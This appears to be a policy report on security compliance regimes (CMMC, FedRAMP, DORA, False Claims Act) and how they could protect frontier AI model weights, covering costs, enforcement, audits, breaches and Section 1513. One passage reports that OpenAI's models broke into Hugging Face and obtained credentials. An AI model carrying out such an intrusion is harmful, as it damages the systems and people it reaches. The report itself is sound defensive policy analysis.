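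Debarment seems to play a much smaller part in the public record on cybersecurity. Honeywell's settlement preserved the government's right to suspend or debar the company, but that does not mean that any agency intends to do so. The Justice Department's annual figures count money recovered, so they do not show how often agencies debar suppliers or cancel contracts.

FedRAMP can also suspend or revoke a cloud service's authorization, but as with GCC High, this is hard once agencies depend on the service. The threat is most credible against small providers with few federal customers, where it also does the least to protect the government.

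### What the record says about deterrence

Insiders started seven of the nine cases in the table, which makes sense because usually only someone with access to the systems can compare a security plan with the security actually in place. Enforcement therefore depends on whether a knowledgeable employee is willing to sue. A company with equally bad security but more loyal or more frightened staff would not appear in the record.

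The settlements are also modest. MORSECORP settled for $4.6 million, while its contracts were worth tens of millions of dollars, according to the whistleblower's complaint. The nine cybersecurity settlements of fiscal 2025 totaled less than the $78 million that RAND cited as the cost of training GPT-4. A frontier AI developer could pay the largest of them without changing its plans.

Liability under the act depends on what a supplier told the government. Mayer Brown reports that a Justice Department official said these cases rest on misrepresentations, not on breaches. This is an advantage for protecting model weights because the government can act before a theft. A developer that falsely claimed to limit outgoing data would be liable even if no spy had yet exploited the gap.

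However, a developer can avoid liability for false statements by promising less. Specific, measurable requirements would make false statements easier to prove, because a promise of "appropriate safeguards" is much harder to prove false than a promise to keep outgoing data below 1 percent of the weights' size each year. But a developer that openly admitted it could not stop a foreign intelligence service would not be committing fraud, however dangerous its model was.

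The prospect of losing federal business would deter some developers more than others. Booz Allen had few other customers, but a developer with large commercial sales could survive without government contracts. A regulator would have more influence if it could delay the developer's next training run, because the developer would then lose ground to its competitors.

### Whistleblower rewards without a federal contract

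The False Claims Act applies to false claims for federal money. If a developer that takes no such money lied to the public about how it protected its weights, an employee could not use the Act to sue on the government's behalf or collect a share of the recovery.

Selling to the government would only partly solve this. Suppose a developer falsely states that two people must approve every copy of the weights on its research cluster, but its contract covers only a separate government chatbot. The statement may not be material to payment for the chatbot. If the agency bought the chatbot at a heavy discount, triple damages might also be very small. The government could still seek a penalty for each invoice, but the penalties for 12 invoices would total at most about $343,000.

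Congress could create a whistleblower reward that does not depend on federal spending. The Securities and Exchange Commission already pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money collected in cases with sanctions above $1 million, even when the government has lost nothing. A similar program for AI security would need a legal duty to protect model weights and fines large enough to share. A reward of a few hundred thousand dollars might not persuade an AI company's engineer to report a violation if they could lose stock worth several million.

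The program would also need a safe way to receive reports, because they would be as useful to a spy as a list of failed security checks. The False Claims Act's sealed filings offer some protection, but lawyers and court staff still handle the documents. A small government office with cleared staff would be a better first recipient, and a law could protect employees from retaliation for reporting there, even if the company never pays a fine.

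## What compliance costs, and who can bear it

To keep its security promises, a supplier has to build the controls, prove that they work, keep them working, and accept that some of its work will go more slowly. DoD's cost estimates for most of CMMC cover only proving that the controls work.

### DoD's estimates

In its 2024 rule, the Department of Defense estimated what each CMMC level would cost a firm. It calculated the assessment costs by multiplying hours of work by hourly rates.

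| Cost | Larger firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 self-assessment, each year | $4,042 | $5,977 |
| Level 2 self-assessment, over three years | $48,827 | $37,196 |
| Level 2 outside assessment, over three years | $117,768 | $104,670 |
| Level 3 government assessment, over three years | $44,445 | $12,802 |
| Building the extra Level 3 controls, once | $21.1 million | $2.7 million |
| Keeping up the extra Level 3 controls, each year | $4.12 million | $490,000 |

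DoD estimated that CMMC Level 1 would cost a small firm more than a large one because it assumed that the small firm would hire an IT provider at about $260 an hour, while the large firm would use its own specialist at about $97 an hour.

Assessors' fees make up less than a third of the $101,752 that a small firm would spend on Level 2 in its assessment year. The firm would pay $31,234 for 120 hours of assessors' work and about $45,800 for an outside IT provider to help it prepare and answer questions. Most of the rest is the cost of a director's time. Cutting the team from three assessors to two, as The Cyber AB proposed, might therefore save about $10,000.

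If roughly 80,000 contractors needed an outside assessment, including the 8,350 that DoD expected to be medium or large, these costs would total about $2.8 billion a year across the industry.

For CMMC Levels 1 and 2, DoD left the cost of building the controls, maintaining them and fixing gaps out of its cost estimates. It reasoned that contractors already had to do this work under older contract clauses, which had required the 15 basic measures since June 2016 and SP 800-171 by the end of 2017. It also assumed that every firm would pass on the first attempt and that a small firm would have only one system to assess.

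That is a defensible way to measure what CMMC added to existing law, but it doesn't reliably predict what a firm will spend. A company new to defense work has to pay for everything at once, and so does an existing contractor that never installed the controls. The 2019 audit and the fraud settlements suggest that there are many such contractors.

Level 3 shows how much the omission matters, because its extra requirements were new and DoD had to count their cost. Over three years, a larger firm would spend about $33.5 million on the additional controls and about $162,000 on its Level 2 and Level 3 assessments combined, so assessments would make up less than half a percent of the total. DoD's own experts estimated the engineering costs, so those figures are less exact than they look.

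The Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2025), the rule that put CMMC into contracts, covers even less of the cost. DoD counted three five-minute tasks for each system, such as entering a score in a database, and left assessment costs to the earlier rule. The public's share came to about $38.6 million a year, or a little over $100 for each of 337,968 affected firms. The number of firms is uncertain because DoD assumed two bidders for each contract and five subcontractors for each bidder.

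On the benefit side, the Department of Defense cited an estimate that malicious cyber activity cost the US economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016, but it did not estimate how much of this loss CMMC would prevent. Stolen weapons drawings may also do harm that an estimate of business losses would not include.

### The $600,000 figure

The U.S. Small Business Administration (SBA) published much higher figures on the day DoD suspended the audits. SBA (2026) estimated that a small firm's total compliance costs could reach about $593,800 per certification with an outside assessment, and about $388,600 with a self-assessment. These are upper figures rather than averages, and the announcement includes no breakdown or method. SBA is also an interested party, since its job is to represent small businesses and it had pressed DoD for changes.

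SBA's totals and DoD's estimates mostly measure different things, and people sometimes confuse them. PilieroMazza, a law firm that represents government contractors, quoted SBA's totals and then called them "assessment costs". DoD estimates that an outside assessment costs less than a fifth of SBA's higher total.

The two agencies do disagree about the price of an outside assessment. Level 2 firms must meet the same 110 requirements whether they assess themselves or hire an outside assessor, so the gap of about $205,000 between SBA's two figures should mainly reflect the method of assessment. DoD estimates that gap at about $67,000 over three years. A shortage of assessors may have raised actual fees, but SBA offers no evidence to show whether this explains the difference.

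Even on SBA's numbers, suspending the outside audits removes only about a third of the cost, because a firm that assesses itself honestly still has to build and run the controls. The suspension would save far more for a firm that reports a good score without doing the work, which is the behavior CMMC was meant to stop.

### What contractors spend the money on

According to the SBA Office of Advocacy, DoD asked companies in a 2026 consultation for their five most prohibitive cost drivers or burdens. The Cyber AB's *Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the DIB* (2026) is a useful answer because the organization has a small IT staff, although it has an interest in blaming costs on something other than assessments. The published version describes the items, but the dollar amounts are blacked out.

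To build the controls, the organization hired an outside company to run its IT and security and paid for a separate enclave on Microsoft's GCC High, which it calls "extremely expensive". Employees from across the organization also spent long hours writing policies and plans. To demonstrate the controls, it paid for a practice assessment before the real one, an expense DoD's estimates do not list separately.

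Upkeep then required weekly log reviews, vulnerability scans, quarterly access checks, and corrections to network diagrams after every change. Software automates some of this, but people still have to organize and interpret the results. Work also slows down because any new device or cloud service might change the boundary the assessors examined.

The Cyber AB concludes that building and maintaining the controls are "without question" the most daunting costs. DoD's Level 3 estimates support this conclusion, so it is credible despite coming from the Cyber AB.

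### Do small firms leave?

DoD suspended the audits partly because it believed they drive firms out of defense work. The passage of its memorandum quoted in SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC* (2026) gives no number of departures. SBA said many firms had left defense work or considered leaving, but gave no number for either. Harper reported that Davies told a conference CMMC was hitting small and medium-sized businesses "inappropriately hard".

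All of this testimony comes from people who met unhappy contractors. It is plausible, because a machine shop that earns $50,000 a year from defense work has no reason to spend $100,000 proving its security, let alone several times that on controls. But the testimony cannot show how many firms left because of CMMC, or whether they were good suppliers.

The Department of Defense acknowledged that it does not track the number of unique bidders for each award, and does not track subcontractors at all, so a small supplier three tiers down the supply chain could quit defense work without appearing in any of the department's figures.

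MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports contrary evidence from a survey by Redspin, a company that sells CMMC services. Most respondents already had Level 2 certification or were still working toward it, and cybersecurity spending had largely stayed the same. But firms that had given up on defense work would have had little reason to answer, and Redspin benefits if contractors believe that their competitors are still pursuing certification.

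Some contractors can recover part of the cost from the government. The Cyber AB notes that defense contractors, unlike its assessor firms, can charge CMMC spending back as an allowable expense. This helps most when a firm's contract reimburses its costs. But a newcomer has to spend the money before it knows whether it will win a contract.

### Fees that grow with the firm

DoD estimates that an outside Level 2 assessment costs a larger firm only about 13 percent more than it costs a small one, so the small firm spends a much larger share of its revenue on it.

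DORA spreads its costs differently, across financial firms and their critical suppliers. Financial firms pay to keep the register, renegotiate contracts and test their systems, but the requirements are proportionate to their size and risk. Critical suppliers pay fees that cover the Lead Overseer's costs. These fees depend on turnover, so a large cloud company pays more than a smaller supplier. Suppliers do not choose the examiners their fees fund.

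Besides the fees, DORA suppliers must spend money to meet the banks' contract terms, and they will probably pass some of this cost on in their prices. A cloud company can spread the cost over thousands of financial customers, but a specialist with five bank clients cannot.

### The bill for an AI developer

Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. The table compares DoD's estimates for larger firms with Anthropic's revenue at that pace, and DoD's estimates for small firms with a hypothetical developer's revenue of $5 million a year.

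| Cost | Anthropic | Developer earning $5 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 outside assessment, over three years | 55 seconds of revenue | About 8 days |
| Extra Level 3 controls, built once | Under 3 hours | About 6.5 months |
| Upkeep of those controls, each year | About 32 minutes | About 5 weeks |

The conclusion holds even though revenue is not profit and a real assessment of a frontier developer would be much larger than DoD's standard case, which allows 200 hours for the assessors. Even a very deep inspection, with ten inspectors working for six months at DoD's rate of about $260 an hour, would cost roughly $2.6 million, or about 20 minutes of Anthropic's revenue. The FedRAMP costs that providers reported to GAO are on a similar scale.

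For the largest developers, then, the price of being checked is no reason to avoid checks. The expensive part is changing how they work.

Suppose, for example, that a developer employs 500 researchers at a full cost of $1 million each a year, and RAND's limits on direct access to the weights waste 5 percent of their time. The loss is $25 million a year, more than 600 times the yearly cost of DoD's Level 2 assessment. The developer would probably worry more about the unfinished research than about the money.

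Data center downtime is another cost. If a developer's training cluster cost $10 billion and stays useful for four years, each idle day wastes about $6.8 million. A 30-day shutdown to install new barriers or replace network equipment would waste about $205 million, excluding construction. These inputs are assumptions, but even if the estimate were ten times too high, the audit fee would still be trivial by comparison.

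Much of this cost depends on timing. Designing an enclave into a new building is far cheaper than rebuilding a working one, which is a good reason for the draft SL5 standard to begin with measures that take years to prepare. A regulator could avoid many shutdowns by publishing its physical requirements before developers sign construction contracts.

Delay also puts a developer at a disadvantage against competitors. A rule that applied to every leading American developer from the same date would remove much of that disadvantage at home, though it would not slow competitors in China. Developers that had already invested in security would benefit from such a rule because their rivals would have to catch up.

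### Pricing SL4 and SL5

DoD's Level 3 cost estimate is the wrong starting point for pricing protection against state attackers, because it leaves out the hardware limits and source-code audits that SL4 would need.

Staffing gives a slightly better sense of scale. At an assumed $500,000 per person, the 100-person security team on RAND's SL4 list would cost $50 million a year, or less than seven hours of Anthropic's revenue. This still leaves out buildings, specialized hardware and lost research time, which are likely to be the largest costs, so it is not a reliable estimate of what SL4 would cost.

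Any cost estimate for SL5 would be more speculative, because some of the necessary technology is immature and the cost depends heavily on how much a government would contribute. Policymakers should distrust precise figures until someone has built and run an SL5 facility.

### Small firms that hold weights

A small frontier developer has probably raised a great deal of money to train a model worth stealing, so it can afford more security than a machine shop with similar revenue. DoD's figure of $2.7 million for a small firm's Level 3 controls is about 3.5 percent of the GPT-4 training cost that RAND cited. Those controls would be painful but affordable for such a developer, while SL4 might be unaffordable.

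Small companies that need another developer's weights, perhaps to test a model or adapt it for a customer, are harder cases. They could be as exposed to theft as the developer, with a fraction of its budget. Exempting them would leave thieves an easy target, but making them pay the full cost of compliance could drive them out of the market.

The Cyber AB suggests two remedies for small defense contractors that could also apply to frontier AI. One is a grant or tax credit to help pay for the controls. The other is to let a small firm work inside a secure environment that the government or a larger contractor provides. The second suits model weights better, because the small firm could do its work without holding a copy of them, and the developer would have one fewer copy to protect.

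## How approved suppliers have fared against attackers

Whether security rules are worth their cost depends largely on how well assessed suppliers withstand attacks. The best-documented case is Microsoft, which announced in June 2016 that FedRAMP had authorized it to handle some of the government's most sensitive data. Seven years later, Chinese spies used a key stolen from the company to read senior officials' email.

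### The Exchange Online intrusion

The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of federal officials and industry experts that investigated major cyber incidents. The Board found that in May and June 2023 a group affiliated with China broke into mailboxes on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. The victims included 22 organizations and more than 500 people, among them Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China. The intruders had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

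The group had a signing key, a secret that Microsoft's systems use to confirm that a login is genuine. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, but a flaw in its software let the key open business and government mailboxes too, so the intruders could reach essentially any Exchange Online account. Microsoft investigated 46 theories of the theft, but when the Board finished its work, the company still did not know how or when the key had left its systems.

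The Board called the intrusion preventable and blamed it on a series of failures at Microsoft. The entries in the right-hand column below are inferences from FedRAMP's rules, not findings of the Board.

| What the Board found | Would a FedRAMP assessor have looked at it? |
|---|---|
| Microsoft stopped replacing its consumer signing keys in 2021, after an outage, and had no alert for old keys | In part: the baselines cover key management in general, but the consumer system may have been outside the boundary |
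| Its software accepted a consumer key for government mail | Probably not: the flaw was unknown, and a check of settings would not reveal it |
| Its systems accepted digital passes that Microsoft had never issued | Probably not: other large providers had defenses against this, but the rules did not consistently call for them |
| It let a compromised laptop from a newly acquired company join its corporate network | Only if the assessor counted the corporate network as part of the service |
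| It lacked the logs to trace the theft of the key | Yes, but the Board thought FedRAMP's minimum for logging was too weak |
| It left an inaccurate public explanation uncorrected for six months | No |

The assessment boundary probably mattered a great deal. An assessor examining government email had little obvious reason to ask about consumer keys, because those keys were not supposed to work there. (Microsoft suspects that the laptop led to the key, but it has no specific evidence.)

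The control lists were also too loose. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that government compliance requirements "do not consistently require sound practices around key management or token issuance". At least one major cloud provider already used each protection the board recommended. Google had rebuilt its login systems after a 2009 intrusion that investigators link to the same group, so in that case an attack seems to have improved security more than any control list did.

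The Board wanted FedRAMP to re-examine old authorizations of widely used services and to hold special reviews in high-impact cases. Nine months after the Board's report, FedRAMP authorized GCC High despite its own reviewers' doubts. Microsoft did respond to the intrusion. Joyce (2024), who sat on the Board as the National Security Agency's director of cybersecurity, credits the company in *Cyber Safety Review Board* with significant effort to improve its foundations.

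A separate intrusion that Microsoft disclosed in January 2024 is a closer parallel to the theft of model weights, because the attackers reached the supplier's own assets. A group that the US government ties to Russia's foreign intelligence service got into Microsoft's corporate email, and then into some of its source code and internal systems. FedRAMP protects such assets only where they could affect agency data.

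The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the Chinese intrusion, using an alert its staff had written for a log available only to customers who paid for a premium license. This is also a warning for AI developers, because the State Department could notice someone reading its own mail, but a developer's customers would not see a thief copying the developer's weights.

### Digital escorts

In July 2025, ProPublica revealed that Microsoft engineers in China had been helping to maintain DoD's cloud systems for nearly a decade. DoD requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents, but Microsoft relies on a global workforce. It therefore used "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who joined the engineers on video calls and entered the engineers' commands into the system.

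The escorts often lacked the skill to judge what they were entering. One contractor advertised the job at a starting rate of $18 an hour. The main requirement was a clearance, and technical skills were only preferred. One escort said "we really can't tell" whether the engineers' work is malicious. A former contractor reported the problem to a DoD hotline in 2024, but the inspector general of DoD's IT agency closed the case and referred it to management.

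Microsoft said it had disclosed the arrangement to the government. ProPublica then obtained the 125-page security plan that the company submitted in February 2025. It explained that screened operators escorted "non-screened personnel" but did not mention China or foreign engineers. DoD's IT agency accepted the plan. Kratos, the assessor that Microsoft paid, said it determines whether a company has documented its controls accurately, but would not say whether Microsoft had done so here. Microsoft had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos, but not directly to federal officials.

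The company defended the practice, saying that foreign staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems and that close monitoring and other safeguards backed up the escorts. It still stopped using engineers in China for DoD's cloud that July.

In August, DoD sent Microsoft a letter of concern about a "breach of trust", opened an investigation and ordered an outside audit, ProPublica reported. The letter was milder than the formal notice that can lead to a contract being terminated. In September, DoD barred personnel from adversary countries and required escorts to be technically qualified in the systems they open to others, according to ProPublica. It also required logs that identify people and the commands they run. A law signed in December barred anyone in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea from direct or indirect access to DoD's cloud. DoD did not respond when ProPublica asked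 that month how the investigation and audit were going.

It is unknown whether any escorted engineer did harm, so this is a case of exposure rather than a proven breach. Someone was supervising the engineers, as the rules required, so the case still shows how a control can satisfy an assessment without working.

AI developers could easily repeat the mistake. RAND's benchmarks and the draft SL5 standard both rely on a second person to approve sensitive operations, which helps only if that person understands the request and feels free to refuse it. An assessor could test this by submitting harmless requests that should be refused and counting how many the approvers accept.

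### Warnings from 2025 and 2026

More recent evidence is thinner. In October 2025, FedRAMP (2025) asked authorized cloud providers to act on an emergency directive about network equipment made by F5. Attackers who exploited the equipment could have stolen credentials and moved through a provider's network. Under another directive, providers had until April 29, 2026 to report which of their systems were affected and what they had done, and FedRAMP threatened to publicly name any that did not follow its rules. A supplier that passes its assessment can still become vulnerable soon afterward because of a flaw in another company's product.

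Attackers are also getting faster. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and performed thousands of actions over a weekend. They reached a limited number of internal datasets and obtained credentials for several services. According to Nextgov's *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out* (2026), FedRAMP's director responded by warning cloud companies but announced no new enforcement. A yearly assessment is little help against an attacker this fast unless the supplier also finds and fixes flaws quickly between assessments.

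### A controlled test of certification

Outsiders can rarely tell from a real breach what an assessor missed, because they do not know which weaknesses were present. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) solved this problem in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* by planting the weaknesses themselves.

The payment card industry requires online shops to pass regular security scans, which the shops buy from commercial companies. Researchers built a working test shop with 35 known flaws. A remote scan could in principle find 29 of them, and the industry's rules required a shop to fix 26 of those before certification. The researchers tested the shop with six scanning services, four of them on the industry's approved list. With each service, they ran a first scan, fixed only the flaws the service required them to fix, and scanned again until the shop passed.

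| Scanning service | On the approved list? | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left in the certified shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| Scanners 1 and 4, which share technology | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 6 | No | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | No | 7 | 25 |

All six services certified a shop that still had serious flaws. None noticed that its customer pages sent sensitive information without encryption. The services also accepted flaws they had found. All six saw that the shop's database was open to the internet, but only two required the researchers to close it.

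The team also ran a gentler scan on 1,203 live websites that take card payments, and 86 percent had at least one flaw that should have blocked certification. This is weaker evidence because the researchers assumed that most of the sites had passed a scan, and because about three-quarters of the failing sites lacked the same protection, an integrity check on outside scripts.

The experiment is only a rough guide to CMMC or FedRAMP. Rahaman and colleagues tested automated external scans costing from under $250 to about $3,000 a year, whereas a CMMC assessor works inside the network. They did not test the on-site audits that the card industry requires of its largest merchants. Their sample was small, and they counted flaws rather than successful attacks.

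The incentives are more comparable, because card scanners, like CMMC assessors and most FedRAMP assessors, depend on fees from the companies they check. The experiment shows that leniency can be measured, but it does not prove that dependence on fees caused it.

A regulator for AI developers could test its inspectors the same way, using a mock research cluster with planted weaknesses and a dummy file in place of the model weights. The inspectors should not know which cluster is the mock. The card industry already evaluates scanners on a test site before approving them, and approved scanners still missed a great deal.

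### Why breach counts mislead

Mitch and colleagues lacked the public data to rank regimes by results, but they found that firms under regimes with weak rules, checks or enforcement more often had gaps in the security measures they adopted. This is useful evidence about compliance, but it does not show how often attackers got in.

Counts of known breaches are not enough to show whether certification reduces risk, because good security includes noticing intruders. Suppose 100 certified firms suffer 10 breaches and detect eight, while 100 uncertified firms suffer 20 and detect four. Certified firms would have twice as many known breaches, so certification would appear to double the risk when it had halved it.

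The Exchange Online case shows the same problem. The State Department caught the intruders because it had the right log, while victims in Britain lacked the enhanced logs that would have helped investigators check Microsoft's account of the breach. Large suppliers such as Microsoft also attract more attacks and more press coverage than a parts maker does. A theft from a small contractor may never become public, and most of the attacks that good security stopped won't either.

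Future breaches may also be less well documented, because the Trump administration has disbanded the Cyber Safety Review Board, whose questioning led Microsoft to correct its public account of the theft.

### Compared with what?

Defenders of these regimes can fairly respond to reports of breaches that no control list can stop every attack, and that regulated suppliers should be compared with the same suppliers under no regime. A baseline removes the easy ways in, which stops less skilled attackers and lets security staff concentrate on the rest. The card experiment supports this, since the strictest scanner left seven of the 29 flaws and even the most lenient forced three fixes. An assessor who makes contractors fix the basic failures that DoD's auditors found in 2019 does some good even if China's best hackers could still get in.

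The strength of the reply depends on the attacker. A criminal looking for any vulnerable company will often move on from one that has fixed 22 of its 29 flaws, but a state that wants that particular company's secrets can keep looking until it finds one of the remaining seven. A baseline therefore helps mostly at the lower end of RAND's scale, while the case for special rules on model weights rests mainly on the upper end.

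A certificate can also do harm by making buyers less careful, as it did when GCC High spread among agencies. Without a regime, some of those agencies might have asked harder questions, though the 2019 audit suggests many would not have asked any.

Even with better statistics, breach rates would probably mean little for AI developers, because there are so few of them. A regulator would learn more from simulated attacks like the ones DORA requires, and from confidential reports of real intrusions. The Board recommended that American cloud providers report every suspected state-backed intrusion to the government, even where no rule requires it. If an AI developer did the same, the government might be able to warn other developers before the same spies attacked them.

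## Procurement contracts as the legal basis for AI developer security

CMMC legally binds companies through their contracts with DoD, because a company that wants DoD's business has to accept DoD's terms. In December 2025, Congress told DoD to use contracts in the same way to protect the AI systems it buys, including their model weights.

### How a clause becomes a duty

A contractual security duty usually comes about in four steps:

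1. Congress passes a law, or the president or an agency sets a policy. This normally instructs officials, so it does not yet bind any company.
2. Procurement officials write an acquisition rule. It contains a contract clause and tells contracting officers, who sign for the government, when to use it.
3. The contracting officer puts the clause in the solicitation, the document that invites companies to bid. Under GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the agency's first draft of a clause for AI, officers "must insert" it in solicitations and contracts for AI capabilities.
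4. The winning company signs the contract and is bound by the clause. The government can also make compliance a condition of award, as it does with CMMC levels, so that a company must qualify before it can win.

Security requirements in procurement contracts bind only the companies that sign a contract containing them. Some clauses include a "flowdown" provision, which requires the main contractor to put the same terms in its subcontracts, so the requirements also reach firms that never deal with the government directly.

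The second step can take years. CMMC began with a provision in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020, according to the law firm Crowell's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), but it did not enter contracts until November 2025. An agency can move faster with a class deviation, which lets its staff use new text before formal rulemaking. In *RGO-2026-01* (2026), for example, GSA told purchasing staff to follow the deviation text instead of the published regulation.

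### What Section 1513 requires

Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, directs DoD to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for "covered" AI and then require contractors to follow it. The full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, under *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025).

Section 1513 defines covered AI as a system that DoD acquires, together with all the components involved in developing and deploying it. These components include source code, model weights, training data, evaluation software, and details of the methods and algorithms used to develop it. Unlike CMMC, Section 1513 is designed to protect the developer's own property, including its know-how.

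The duties apply to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts covered AI under an agreement with DoD. A cloud provider that stores a copy of the weights for DoD would therefore be covered too.

The framework must address counterfeit parts, poisoned training data, tampering, and the exposure or theft of AI systems. It must also address insider threats, but that provision refers only to DoD's own workforce. A developer's researchers usually have far more access to the weights, and DoD could add the risk they pose because the list of risks is not exhaustive.

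Congress wanted security proportional to the harm that theft or tampering could do to national security or foreign policy. DoD must prioritize the most capable systems. The strictest requirements should give those systems about the same protection as "national security systems", the government's term for systems used in intelligence, military command and weapons. That standard is much higher than CMMC Level 2.

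Congress also gave DoD reasons to limit the security requirements. DoD must tailor them narrowly to each company's work where practicable, and it must weigh their benefits against how much they would slow AI development. It must also seek to collaborate with industry and academia on the framework.

To bind contractors, DoD must amend DFARS, its supplement to the federal purchasing rules, "or take other similar action". It must build the framework on NIST's publications and on existing programs such as CMMC "to the maximum extent feasible". The framework and the contract requirements have no due date. The only fixed deadline is for a status update to Congress within 180 days, which Crowell calculates as June 16, 2026.

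The table applies the definitions to five situations. DoD's eventual rules could settle the doubtful ones.

| Situation | Would Section 1513 reach the weights? |
|---|---|
| DoD buys a developer's standard model directly | Yes, probably including copies on the developer's research systems |
| DoD buys a special government version | Yes for that version, but unclear for the commercial model behind it |
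| DoD uses a model through a cloud company | Yes for the cloud company's copy. The developer is covered only if it has its own agreement with DoD, or if DoD makes the cloud company pass the duty on |
| A developer has trained a newer model that DoD has not acquired | No |
| A developer does no business with DoD | No |

The fourth situation is the most worrying, because a developer's newest model is likely to be its most capable.

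### What DoD has delivered

There is no public sign of the framework or of a draft clause. The Washington Examiner's July commentary *Binders won't stop bullets* noted that the June deadline for the status update had passed. DoD owed that update to congressional committees, so it may have delivered it without publishing it.

A companion provision had firmer dates. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) lists a department-wide AI security policy due within 180 days and a report due by August 31, 2026. But the provision covers DoD's own practices and does not by itself impose requirements on developers.

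Section 1513 also depends on CMMC, which is partly suspended. DoD could still write AI requirements and let developers assess themselves, but CMMC's history gives little reason to trust self-assessments. The strictest requirements would fit best at Level 3, where DoD has stopped new assessments. DoD is also reviewing all of CMMC, so officials might soon have to rewrite any AI extension they drafted now.

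A developer's weights do not become government information just because DoD buys the model. To protect them under CMMC, DoD would have to create a new category of protected asset as well as add controls.

The words "to the maximum extent feasible" probably allow DoD to put the AI requirements in a separate DFARS clause and send its own inspectors to the few developers that matter most, without waiting for the CMMC review. Setting this up would take longer than adding a new CMMC level would have if the program were running normally.

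### Proposals in Congress for 2027

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI point out that the annual National Defense Authorization Act is a key opportunity for AI legislation because it is one of the few bills Congress must pass. Several members of Congress have proposed adding to Section 1513's approach.

The most detailed is a bipartisan bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes what it would require of companies with DoD deals for AI worth $100 million or more. They would have to:

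- disclose their security measures and who has access to model weights;
- report theft of weights and other national security incidents within 72 hours of discovery;
- report material vulnerabilities and worrying model behavior within seven days;
- certify at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate.

These duties would be more useful than the dollar threshold suggests, because they cover the developer's own security practices and not just the service it sells to DoD. A developer might have to report a theft from a research cluster even if the government's copy was untouched. But the bill would mostly give DoD information. The accompanying security guidance would be voluntary, so a developer could accurately report poor protection without improving it.

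The $100 million threshold also raises a drafting problem. DoD's 2025 awards were worth "up to" $200 million each, so a company might fall outside the rule if only money spent counted.

On June 2, Gillibrand had introduced a separate bill, *S. 4656* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would also set 72-hour and seven-day deadlines for reporting AI incidents. According to PolicyRisk's *S. 4656*, each report would have to state whether anyone had accessed or altered model weights. That month, a House member filed an amendment with the House Rules Committee (2026) that would direct DoD to issue voluntary guidance on insider threats at AI contractors.

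According to Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks has linked the reporting idea to the defense act. But the Senate bill was still a proposal when Vincent described it in October, and an amendment that has been filed can be left out of the final act for fiscal 2027.

### The General Services Administration's AI clause

GSA has moved much faster than DoD, but its draft AI procurement clause does little to protect model weights. GSA published the first draft on March 6, 2026. It covers AI bought through GSA's schedule contracts, the standing agreements that agencies use to order commercial products. Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026) notes that GSA could add the clause to existing contracts as well as new ones.

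After two rounds of comments, GSA issued the clause as a class deviation that took effect on October 19. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause will remain policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. The process took a little over seven months, compared with nearly six years for CMMC.

The clause became narrower as it was revised. The first draft's title referred to safeguarding "Artificial Intelligence Systems". By August, it referred to safeguarding data within large language model systems (Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*, 2026). A senior Nvidia executive had argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". In the final version, the flowdown requirements apply only to subcontractors that handle government data.

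That limit is sensible for a rule about government data, but a developer that gives its model to a cloud company to run for an agency might never handle the agency's data, and so might have no duties under the clause. The duties Will describes cover matters such as factual accuracy, access to government data, and notice within seven days of changes that weaken a model's safeguards, and none of them requires a developer to prevent theft of its weights.

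GSA's experience shows that the government can put an AI clause into contracts quickly. It could add a clause on model weight security the same way, though developers would probably oppose it more strongly because it would affect how they run their research.

### What the contracts are worth

A government's leverage as a buyer depends partly on how much the supplier needs the money. In 2025, DoD announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies. Anthropic's agreement, awarded in July, was to run for two years.

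Anthropic's revenue was about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so the full $200 million equals about 26 hours of revenue, or 13 hours a year over two years. The award mattered more in July 2025, when the company was far smaller, but AI developers have grown so quickly that any fixed sum soon becomes a weak incentive.

The award is also small next to the possible cost of strict security. In the earlier example, shutting down a $10 billion training cluster for 30 days wasted about $205 million, slightly more than the whole award. No developer would accept that cost for this one contract if it gained nothing else from the work.

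In May 2026, DoD made further agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Vincent reports that the eight companies agreed to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". Even if these deals turn out to be larger than the earlier ones, they will matter less to Google or Microsoft than to a young company with few other customers.

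A developer may want government work for prestige, access to difficult problems, or sales to defense contractors that build its model into their products, as well as for the payment. Those indirect sales could be worth far more than the government's purchases, and they became a central issue in the dispute between DoD and Anthropic.

### The dispute between DoD and Anthropic

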